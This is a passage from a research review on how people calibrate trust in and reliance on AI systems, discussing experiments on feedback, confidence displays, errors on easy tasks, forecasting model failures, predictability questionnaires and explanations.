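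Self-confidence was not related to how often students followed the system or how well they performed with it. Trust after practice was modestly related to following the green cues (r = 0.31) and to later performance (r = 0.32). But these correlations appear to be calculated across all 80 students, and those with the better system trusted it more, followed it more and performed better. The difference between the systems could therefore have produced much of both correlations, even if trust made no difference among students who used the same system.

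The difference between trust and reliance is clearer in the results for feedback. Students who received feedback followed the system's cues more. Wiczorek and Meyer write in their abstract that feedback also raised trust, but their results show no such effect. Among students using the better system, average trust at the end was 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without it. Students seem to have learned to use the system more without reporting more trust in it.

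Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that students treated the task as teamwork and so felt obliged both to use the system they were given and to contribute something themselves. This would explain why they underused a good system and overused a poor one, although the experiment did not measure how students saw their role.

Wiczorek and Meyer's advice to ignore the worse system is too strict, though. A system that is worse than a person on average can still be better on the cases she finds hard. Suppose a student correctly judges 62 of 100 pictures with certainty and guesses on the other 38, getting half of them right. Alone, she gets 62 + 19 = 81 right. If the system is right about 70% of the pictures in both groups, she could get 62 + 26.6, or about 89, right by following it only where she would otherwise guess. The real students did worse with the system than people did alone, perhaps because they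 followed it on pictures they could have judged themselves.

### How trust before a decision affects it

People's general level of trust in an AI can also distort particular decisions. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 problems in a row and a simulated AI assistant. Participants answered each problem alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the right answer, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. Ordinary participants, 30 in each science condition, answered school science questions with two possible answers and were right 67% of the time unaided. Twenty doctors worked on medical cases and were right 74% of the time unaided.

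The researchers looked at decisions where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. More trust therefore made doctors more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

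Across the tasks, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. The correlation would be lower for single decisions, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the scatter. They also did not manipulate participants' trust, so some of the relationship may reflect differences between people. A participant who knows little science may both trust the AI more and have better reasons to change her answer.

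General trust is a particularly poor guide when the user and the AI disagree. In the science task, the AI with accurate confidence figures was right 71% of the time. Suppose a participant answered 67 of 100 questions correctly and the AI's errors were unrelated to hers. Only the AI would be right on 0.71 × 33 = 23.4 questions, and only the participant on 0.29 × 67 = 19.4, so the AI would be right in only about 55% of disagreements. A participant who had learned the AI's average accuracy, and rated her trust at 7 out of 10, could easily overestimate its accuracy when she had to choose between its answer and her own.

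The AI's confidence in the particular answer would help her more. Let *c* be the confidence of a well-calibrated AI and *u* the participant's chance of being right alone. On a question with two answers, and with unrelated errors, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

c(1 − u) / [c(1 − u) + u(1 − c)]

With *u* at 0.67, this is about 82% when the AI is 90% confident and about 42% when it is 60% confident. She should switch in the first case and keep her answer in the second, however much she trusts the AI in general. If she is unusually sure of her own answer, she should switch only when the AI's confidence is higher.

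Srinivasan and Thomason then changed the AI's behaviour according to the last trust rating. When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer, and participants had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. This reduced rejections of correct advice at those moments by 13–31%. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons its answer might be wrong, which reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23%. Final accuracy improved in both cases. Always showing the explanations was less useful, and always showing supporting ones made the doctors less accurate.

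In the science task, participants with high trust also did better when they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice. Waiting gave them no information about when the AI fails, so some of them must have already known enough to make a better decision but not used that knowledge until they had to wait. A 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help participants with low trust.

### Knowing about a failure and acting on it

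A 2020 drone experiment also suggests that information about a failure may not change what people do. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants could inspect a road for potholes themselves or leave it to the drone's automation. When the weather turned bad, they could see and hear the change, and an indicator showed that the automation had become much less reliable. Participants who got no further prompt kept using the automation about as much as before, although manual inspection was now more accurate. Groups cued to reconsider their reliance were better at telling potholes from other things in the bad weather. The unprompted participants may have overlooked the indicator, or understood it and carried on out of habit.

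Users can also react too strongly to a single failure. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants gave a percentage, saw the AI's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far they moved towards the AI:

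weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction)

If a participant's first answer is 40%, the AI's is 60% and her final answer is 55%, the weight is 0.75. A final answer of 65% goes past the AI's and gives 1.25, while 35% moves away from it and gives −0.25. Ahn and colleagues call this measure behavioural trust, but in Lee and See's terms it measures reliance.

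Participants who learned the outcome after each prediction gave the AI's advice more weight, but their predictions improved only modestly. Feedback led some to adjust their predictions past the advice and others to move away from it. When people followed the advice and then learned that their own first guess had been better, they trusted the AI much less on later couples and often contradicted it. That is an overreaction, because even when a perfectly calibrated AI gives a 70% chance of a second date, there will be no second date three times in ten. Participants could rarely learn from ten couples which of the AI's predictions to doubt, whereas Wiczorek and Meyer's students had 200 trials with their system after practice.

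Knowing how a system works may not help either. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes offered ungrammatical suggestions. Participants who had read about how the system worked understood it better and found it more usable than those who had read about what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Understanding how the assistant worked may have reassured them without helping them spot the bad suggestions. They could have caught these by reading each suggestion carefully, without having to predict when the assistant would fail.

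These results don't establish how far accurate prediction alone leads to appropriate use. Bansal and colleagues inferred what workers knew from the workers' behavior, and Srinivasan and Thomason asked about the AI's general helpfulness, not whether it would be right about the next problem. An experiment by Hartzler, a researcher at CAE USA, comes closer to measuring prediction because participants reported their confidence in recommendations as they received them. They complied more often when their confidence was high, which shows that people act on their expectations, but those expectations could be wrong.

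To test whether people who can predict an AI's failures rely on it more wisely, an experimenter would have to record the user's forecast, the user's decision and the AI's actual performance in every case. Suppose an AI is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, and a user forecasts 18 of those failures but overrides the AI in only 12 of the 18. She accepts 18 wrong answers, 12 because she did not foresee the failure and 6 although she did. Better knowledge of when the AI fails could prevent the 12 unforeseen errors, while a pause or a clearer rule for taking over might prevent the other 6. The experimenter should ask only half the participants for forecasts, because a person who has just predicted a failure may feel obliged to act on that prediction.

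## Errors on easy tasks and forecasts of where AI will fail

People often predict where a machine will fail before they have seen it fail, and they commonly assume that it will struggle where people struggle. In the Harvard Griffin GSAS profile *Raphaël Raux*, Raux, an economics PhD candidate who studies this assumption, describes it as a common misconception. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) point out in *Human Learning about AI* that ChatGPT passed a business school exam in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". The long-standing observation that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines is known as Moravec's paradox.

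Researchers now use the term "jagged frontier" to describe how an AI system fails at some tasks that people find easy and succeeds at others that they find hard. These failures may still be regular. If a program always miscounts letters, its errors are easy to predict for anyone who knows this, but not for someone who judges each task by how hard she would find it herself. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) observed in *On the Perception of Difficulty* that researchers had estimated difficulty for people and for AI separately without adequately comparing the two.

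### What an easy mistake seems to reveal

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the reasoning behind the assumption with a model borrowed from school testing. In the model, each test-taker has a single level of ability, each task has a level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failing an easy task is therefore strong evidence of low ability, because able test-takers rarely do so, while failing a hard task is weaker evidence because they fail those too.

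Suppose an aid is equally likely to be good or poor. A good aid gets 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones right, and a poor aid gets 80% and 30%. This table shows what a user should conclude from a single result.

| What the user sees | Chance that the aid is good | Chance that it gets the next hard task right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| A failure on an easy task | 9% | 33% |
| A failure on a hard task | 36% | 41% |
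| A success on an easy task | 55% | 47% |
| A success on a hard task | 67% | 50% |

The easy failure lowers her forecast for hard tasks by 12 points, three times as much as the hard failure does. This is sound reasoning if tasks that are easy for her are also easy for the aid. Dreyfuss and Raux write the possible mistake as a formula, in which λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far a person projects human difficulty onto the machine:

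perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If counting letters has a difficulty of 5 out of 100 for people and 70 for a chatbot, a user with a λ of 0.8 will estimate its difficulty for the chatbot as 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 70 = 18. When the chatbot fails, she will be surprised and will underestimate its overall ability.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two studies in which people detected targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. In both studies, people whose aid made errors on easy trials mistrusted it and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than people whose aid erred only on difficult ones. They also became more willing to report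 a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

In the first study, users of an aid that missed targets only on easy trials doubted it on difficult ones, where it caught the targets and they needed the most help. They could have looked for targets themselves on easy trials and followed the aid on difficult ones. Madhavan and her colleagues suggest giving operators specific information about an aid's limitations so that they can compare its accuracy with their own. But such information can change trust without improving decisions, as it did for Masalonis's air traffic controllers.

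### Forecasting ChatGPT's exam results

To test whether people assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and gave them to adults online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, and people averaged 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so the share of people who got a problem wrong barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would.

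The researchers then paid 911 people to forecast ChatGPT's answers. On average, participants gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. They expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Another 222 people forecast the answers of a randomly chosen person. As the problems got harder, these forecasts fell about twice as steeply as the forecasts for ChatGPT. People therefore expected problems that are hard for humans to be hard for ChatGPT too, but to a lesser degree.

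Their forecasts were wrong, but human difficulty is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows little about a machine, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that AI performance is unrelated to it in general. In a more serious test, participants forecast ChatGPT's performance on a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and revised their forecast. As the model predicts, failures lowered forecasts more when the other problem was easier, and successes raised them more when it was harder.

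However, an easy failure lowered the forecast by only about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. Each extra point of human difficulty reduced the drop in the forecast after a failure by 0.076 percentage points, and the easy and hard failures that participants saw differed by about 68 points in difficulty. For successes, the effect on the forecast differed by about 13 percentage points between easy and hard problems.

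People can also learn not to rely on the assumption. In an experiment with 117 participants, Dreyfuss and Raux marked grade school problems with blue borders and high school problems with green ones. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Over 60 rounds, participants chose whether a person or the AI would answer, then saw whether the answer was correct. They then assigned 10 problems of each colour to people or the AI. The best choice was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI, which would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything.

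When the researchers presented the AI as human-like and named it Morgan, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% used the AI for everything. When they called it a black box and didn't describe it in human terms, the figures were 73% and 15%. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that a human-like appearance encourages people to expect AI to find the same tasks difficult as humans do. Results from an earlier sample of 309 people, who did not see the school labels, support this only in part. The black box presentation again made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Still, most people in the later experiment made the best choice with either presentation, probably because the colours made the pattern obvious and they got feedback on every choice.

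### Mistakes no person would make

An error can also seem unlike a human one because the answer is strange, however easy or hard the question is. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to the closest of its prewritten answers, so its mistakes are good answers to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install a car seat is as useless as a comparison of baby food brands, but it is a much more understandable mistake.

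The 905 participants, all parents or people expecting or hoping to become parents, saw three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey and then two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable mistakes for one group and odd mistakes for the other. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. The odd mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. When offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 39% of the people who had seen odd mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Only about 6 people in the odd-mistake group (1.3%) and 15 in the other (3.3%) used it within three weeks, so the evidence about actual use is limited.

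Dreyfuss and Raux consider the odd mistakes no better evidence of poor quality than the understandable ones, because Dewey's measure of similarity differs from people's. The participants could not have known this from five conversations. Dreyfuss and Raux also asked them to estimate the chance that Dewey would answer a random question correctly, but not whether they could predict which questions it would get wrong. The odd mistakes may have made Dewey seem less accurate, less predictable or both.

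### What one answer tells people about the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question and asked again. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their forecast at all, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change it. They collected 18,972 examples.

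Vafa and colleagues used these to build a statistical model of how people generalise. The model estimated a 46% chance that someone would change their forecast after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour had little effect on forecasts for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them. This fits the reasoning about easy errors, although the researchers caution that such interpretations do not always hold.

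This way of generalising can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If a user gives the first model only arithmetic, it makes no mistakes. If she concludes that the second is good at all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong.

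Vafa and his colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They took a user's belief *b* that a model's answer would be right and scored it as *b* if the answer was right and α(1 − *b*) if it was wrong. They then rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. A user would use the model only when *b* exceeded α/(1 + α), so a larger α, which gives more weight to wrong answers, represents a more cautious user. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight for a user who required 50% confidence (0.569) and the worst for one who required 99% (0.379).

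The second result is weak evidence against GPT-4, since the best model at that threshold scored only 0.392. The beliefs came from the statistical model, not from people deciding whether to use GPT-4, and the survey did not name any AI. People who knew they were using GPT-4 might have made different forecasts. The finding is more useful as a warning that a model's average accuracy does not determine how well people can choose tasks for it.

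### Judging an answer on the screen

These forecasts all concern answers that people have not yet seen, but Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people also judged answers badly after reading them. Participants read a model's answer to a difficult exam or trivia question, with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

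The researchers calculated how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. People scored 0.59 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and 0.60 with PaLM2. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

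Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the exam questions, though the choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who had seen the models do better elsewhere would have expected higher accuracy. Most participants also lacked expertise in the exam subjects. When they replaced a model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

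The language models in these studies came out between 2022 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the reported error rates are out of date. The way people infer where AI will fail may last longer, but it could also change as more users learn that AI makes strange mistakes.

### Bidding to use a diagram tool

An error on an easy task could reduce reliance on a tool by making it seem worse or by making people less sure where it will fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected that people would feel less able to predict a tool's failures if its errors did not match what humans find difficult, and would therefore pay less to use it. They preregistered their hypotheses and tested them on 577 US adults, recruited online with quotas for age, gender and race.

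Participants first watched a tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch and a text prompt by a hypothetical person, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and earned 10 cents for a correct guess. The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, arranged in a straight line or with one complication, such as a fork. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten diagrams. The failures were on the simplest diagrams in half the conditions and on the most complex in the other half. The diagrams appeared in order of increasing or decreasing difficulty, which made the pattern of failures easier to notice. Participants then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

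Participants then moved on to eight new diagrams. For each one, they could bid for the chance to write a prompt themselves and win 50 cents if the tool drew the diagram correctly. They did not see the results until the end, so they could not learn more about the tool while bidding.

The bidding procedure gives people a reason to bid what using the tool is worth to them. A participant names the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she pays it and uses the tool. Otherwise she keeps her money and does not use the tool. If she bids too low, she may miss a price she would have been willing to pay, and if she bids too high, she may have to pay more than the tool is worth to her. If she cares only about her average winnings and expects to succeed with probability *p*, her best bid is 50*p* cents. The last column of this table uses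 that rule to convert average bids into expected success.

| Errors in the ten examples | Success rate participants saw | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

Seeing more errors significantly reduced participants' bids, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted. But lowering the success rate that participants saw by 40 percentage points reduced the rate implied by their bids by only 12. Bids reflect more than trust in the tool, because participants also had to write the prompt and may have doubted their ability to do so.

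People bid 23 cents on average after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, which was not a significant difference (about 1 cent after adjustment, p = 0.161). The difficulty of the diagrams did not matter more when there were several errors.

Difficulty did affect answers to a questionnaire that participants completed before and after the task, with items such as "Using AI increases my productivity." Scores changed less favourably after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones, by 0.09 points (one-sided p = 0.036). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The items concern AI in general, not the diagram tool.

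Anthis and colleagues found a larger effect among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five errors, this group bid significantly less if the errors were on simple diagrams. They also bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI more often and had seen the same errors. Perhaps people who follow AI had already heard that it fails at simple things. But this analysis was exploratory. The 9-cent gap also has a standard error of about 1 cent, roughly the same as that of the comparison across all 577 people, even though each condition had only about 96 people. The test may have counted each bid as a separate observation, which would overstate the evidence.

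### What the missing effect could mean

Confidence in forecasting may still affect reliance, because the researchers assumed that participants lost confidence but did not measure it. They recorded bids, the expected difficulty of each new diagram, and general attitudes to AI. Participants' yes-or-no guesses during the demonstration could show how accurately they forecast the tool's performance, but not how sure they felt. Asking for a percentage instead would have helped measure both.

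Users may not have lost confidence in predicting the tool's failures, because a tool that fails on all five simple diagrams and succeeds on all five complex ones is as regular as one that does the reverse. Anthis and colleagues explain their result similarly. They distinguish how well a tool's failures match a user's expectations from how clearly the user sees where the tool fails, and they think both patterns were about equally clear.

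The errors on simple diagrams may also not have surprised participants much. A three-box diagram is simpler than a seven-box one, but even the simpler diagram is a harder task than spotting an obvious target. Participants could also blame the hypothetical person's prompt instead of the tool. Madhavan's participants did the detection task themselves, so they could more easily see that the aid had missed something obvious. The summary of the demonstration may also have mattered, since it drew attention to the number of errors just before bidding began.

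Anthis and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect. They chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, but even the difference between one error and five was only 6 cents. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, an easy failure lowered forecasts by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one, which would be worth 2.5 cents in a bid for 50 cents. The 1-cent difference that Anthis and colleagues found is compatible with an effect of that size or with no effect. A 2022 study they cite, by Papenmeier and colleagues, also found that people judged a predictive model less accurate when it erred on tasks described as easy.

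Average bids also don't show what people know about the pattern. Suppose half the new diagrams are simple and half are complex, and three participants have each seen five errors. Their best bids, in cents, would be roughly as follows.

| What the participant has learned | Simple diagrams | Complex diagrams | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool fails on simple diagrams | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| The tool fails on complex diagrams | 50 | 0 | 25 |
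| The tool fails half the time | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If prices were spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents, each of the two participants who knew the pattern would gain an average of 12.5 cents per diagram, and the one who knew only the error rate would gain 6.25 cents. All three would have the same average bid, so a researcher would have to compare bids on simple and complex diagrams to see whether people had learned where the tool fails.

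Even a real loss of confidence would not necessarily lower bids. For example, one participant might be certain that the tool has a 60% chance of success, while another thinks the chance is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. Both would see a 60% chance of winning on any single diagram. Anthis and colleagues appeal to risk aversion, but ordinary risk aversion would lead both participants to bid the same amount. The less certain participant would bid less only if she disliked unknown odds themselves, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Some people have this aversion, but the experiment did not test for it.

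Anthis and colleagues propose another experiment, which would vary how easily people can notice the pattern in the AI's errors, for instance by tying errors to unusual characters in the labels or making them random. They expect an obscure pattern to reduce reliance more than a pattern of errors on tasks people find easy. The experiment would vary how regular the errors are, but researchers would still need to ask participants how sure they are of each forecast.

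## How predictable a system feels, and whether the feeling is accurate

Anthis and colleagues expected some of their participants to lose confidence in their ability to predict the diagram tool, but did not ask them about it. The best-known questionnaires in this field measure trust, and they differ in whether they include feeling able to predict a machine as part of trust.

### Predictability in trust questionnaires

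Madsen and Gregor (2000), in *Measuring Human-Computer Trust*, count the feeling that a system is predictable as part of trust. Their 25-item scale covers a system's reliability, technical competence and understandability, along with the user's faith in the system and personal attachment to it. For one understandability item, users rate how strongly they agree that they know what will happen the next time they use the system because they understand how it behaves. The driver with the theory about faded paint would strongly agree, which would raise her trust score.

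The trust scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) has no item on predictability. Users rate 12 items, such as whether the system is deceptive, whether it is dependable, and whether they are wary of it. The closest item is whether they are familiar with the system, but a user can be familiar with a system without knowing what it will do next.

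*Theoretical Considerations and Development of a Questionnaire to Measure Trust in Automation* (Körber, 2018) uses separate items to measure how predictable a system seems and how much the user trusts it. One group of items covers understanding and predictability, including whether the system reacts unpredictably and whether it is hard to tell what it will do next. Two other items cover whether the user trusts the system and can rely on it.

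A trust scale that includes predictability can't show whether one causes the other, because the two scores will tend to move together even if predictability is unrelated to everything else on the scale. If a questionnaire averages five groups of items whose scores vary equally and are uncorrelated, each group will still have a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the overall score. If an experimenter raises felt predictability by 2 points and changes nothing else, the "trust" score will rise by 0.4 points. She might conclude that predictability builds trust, but the score rose only because it includes predictability.

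Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping Körber's two scores apart, or by using the scale by Jian and her colleagues with a separate measure of predictability.

### A questionnaire about prediction alone

Schuff and colleagues built such a measure in 2026. They first asked 20 online workers what it meant to understand an AI system, and most of them mentioned being able to predict it. The researchers then wrote 60 candidate items. Six experts rated these for relevance and clarity, and 25 more workers rephrased items in their own words and explained their answers. Some workers who described themselves as neutral chose 5 on a scale whose midpoint is 4, so the researchers put a verbal label on every point. These rounds left 12 items, and a larger test reduced them to six.

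Two of the six items cover whether the system is predictable and whether the user can tell what it will probably do. Another two cover whether she has seen enough of its responses to predict it. The last two cover whether it follows a consistent pattern and whether she can tell why it makes its decisions. Her score is the average of her six answers, from 1 to 7.

None of the items mentions failures. This matters little for a program that labels restaurant reviews, because a person who can see that a review is favourable and expects the program to label it negative is predicting an error. It matters more for a weather forecast, because a user may know exactly what the forecast will be without knowing whether it will come true.

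The larger test used a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about the right answer. Two hundred people each saw one of five versions. Ratings were about 2 points higher for a consistent version with many examples than for a highly inconsistent one. Doubling the number of examples from a slightly inconsistent version raised ratings by only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

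Each person tended to answer the six items similarly (Cronbach's α = 0.96), and the three pairs of items correlated at 0.88 to 0.90. The scale is consistent, but people barely distinguished between having seen too little of the program and the program being erratic. For a driver with a new car, that distinction determines whether more experience will help.

### Forecasting a program that is wrong half the time

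The same researchers then used the scale in their experiment with restaurant reviews. The program adds up the scores of the words in a review and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. It handles negation badly, so it labelled "I don't like it!" positive and "Not bad!" negative.

The study had 200 participants in eight groups of 25. Six groups used the regular program. They saw its labels either alone, with a heatmap that shaded the important words, or with a bar chart of the same information, and half of these groups could also type in their own sentences. The other two groups used versions with random noise. Everyone studied 20 labelled reviews, predicted the program's labels for new ones, and then rated how predictable it was and how much they trusted it.

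The program mislabelled half of the reviews that participants studied and half of the new ones. Someone who always expected the right label would therefore have predicted its labels correctly 50% of the time, the same as by guessing. To do better, participants had to learn which kinds of reviews the program mislabelled.

Participants found the program fairly predictable, giving it an average rating of 5.39. These ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with trust but only 0.05 with the share of correct forecasts, so a participant's rating alone was a very poor guide to how well she could forecast the program.

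Schuff and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the subject misled people. Anyone can judge a restaurant review, so participants may have thought that knowing the right answer meant knowing what the program would answer. This would explain why participants noticed inconsistency with the coloured shapes but not with the reviews.

### What the two regressions show

The researchers also ran two regressions that allowed for curved relationships. A regression estimates how one measure varies with another among people who are otherwise alike.

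The outcome in the first regression was how predictable people found the program. People who trusted it more found it more predictable, but people who forecast it more accurately did not reliably find it more predictable (p = 0.14). The outcome in the second regression was how accurately people forecast the program. People who found it more predictable were somewhat more accurate than others with equal trust (p = 0.01), while people who trusted it more were less accurate than others who found it equally predictable (p < 0.01).

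Felt predictability was related to correct forecasts in the second regression, even though the simple correlation between them was almost zero. This table shows how that can happen, using percentages of correct forecasts for 200 invented participants.

| | Program feels unpredictable | Program feels predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 60% (75 people) | 68% (25 people) |
| High trust | 44% (25 people) | 52% (75 people) |
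| Everyone | 56% | 56% |

In each row, the forecasts of people who find the program predictable are 8 points better. But most of these people also trust the program, and the forecasts of people who trust it are 16 points worse, so the two differences cancel out in the bottom row. A researcher would learn nothing from how predictable a user finds the system without also knowing how much the user trusts it.

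Schuff and colleagues conclude that felt predictability predicts correct forecasts but not the other way round, but this is not evidence of a one-way effect. In an ordinary linear regression with the same control variables, the test of the link between two variables gives the same p-value whichever is the outcome, so the difference between the study's two p-values must come from how the curved models fitted the data. Participants also made their forecasts before they rated the program, so the ratings could not have caused the forecasts.

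The finding that higher trust went with worse forecasts depends heavily on how bad the program was. A participant who noticed that it had trouble with negation would forecast it well and have good reason to distrust it. With a better program, the relationship could easily reverse. Suppose a program labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and two users have no idea which ones it gets wrong. One trusts it completely, always expects the right label, and makes 90 correct forecasts. The other expects errors on 30 reviews chosen at random and makes about 66 correct forecasts, 63 on the reviews where they expect the right label and 3 on the reviews where they expect an error.

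The trust scale is another weakness. A single shared factor accounted for an estimated 71% of the variation in total scores for felt predictability but only 10% for trust, so two participants with the same trust score may have had quite different attitudes. Schuff and colleagues also do not report the simple correlation between trust and correct forecasts. The negative relationship is plausible for people who trust a poor program, but it is weak evidence about trust in general.

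### Whether explanations improve forecasts

In the same experiment, the heatmaps and bar charts did not affect how well people predicted what the program would do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) had already tested this question more directly, with 32 undergraduates who had some training in computer science or statistics. One program labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

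In one test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the program's answers to new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the answers to the new cases again. In the other, they saw a case and the program's answer, and predicted its answer to an altered version of the case, with and without an explanation of the original answer. The researchers balanced the cases so that students could not succeed just by knowing the right answer.

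Before seeing explanations, students predicted about 63% of the answers correctly for film reviews and 71% for income. The table shows the change in accuracy after they saw them, in percentage points.

| What the explanation showed | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| How much each word or fact counted (a method called LIME) | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| A rule that was enough to produce the answer | +1.7 | +5.0 |
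| The most similar case the program knew | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Small changes that would reverse the answer | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only the 11.3-point gain was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, explanations that used similar cases also gave a significant gain of 9.5 points on altered cases. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one if no explanation worked. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could have missed useful effects. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a similar result for a program that answers questions about pictures, where highlighting parts of the picture did not help people predict its answers.

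Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the program had reached its answer. These ratings did not reliably indicate whether the students would forecast correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in forecasting accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

One of their examples suggests why a clear explanation may not help. The program labeled a review positive that called a film "bittersweet", and according to the explanation, that word was enough to produce the label. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule did not cover reviews without "bittersweet", so students still had to guess the label. Similarly, the driver's theory about faded paint does not cover roads with fresh paint, so she is wrong to assume that lane keeping will work on all of them.

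More recent evidence is more favourable. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied explanations that language models write for their own answers. Participants saw a "robot" answer a yes-or-no question, then predicted its answer to a related question, with and without its explanation. The explanations improved people's predictions. They also improved other language models' predictions, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, although the gains depended on how the researchers had written the related questions.

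An explanation in words can state a fact that applies to other cases. If a robot explains that Aristotle could not have used a laptop because he died long before laptops were invented, a person can guess how it will answer the same question about Plato. But the explanation may not help the person predict the robot's mistakes, because a robot with this information will usually be right about Plato too.

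### Testing people who think they understand

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth and first demonstrated it with everyday devices and natural phenomena. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it among people using an AI that estimated borrowers' risk of defaulting on a loan.

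Participants saw a table of loan requests in which red or blue shading showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. They could sort the table, load new requests and try out imaginary borrowers. They then wrote down how the AI worked, forecast its answers to eight questions and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. One group of 107 people took part online, and another group of 40 took part with a moderator present.

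| Average rating after | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI's estimates alone | 4.33 | not asked |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the AI worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Forecasting its answers | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood the AI better. Writing their own account of the AI lowered the moderated group's ratings of their own understanding, but had no significant effect on the online group, who spent less time writing. Forecasting the AI's answers did not lower either group's ratings. Most online participants lowered their ratings only when they saw which of their forecasts were wrong. A driver who mentally forecasts what lane keeping will do, but never checks those forecasts, could therefore remain confident for years.

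Participants averaged 2.7 correct answers out of eight online and 2.9 with a moderator, while guessing would average 1.9. Some used partial information to form rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and overlooked other relevant facts.

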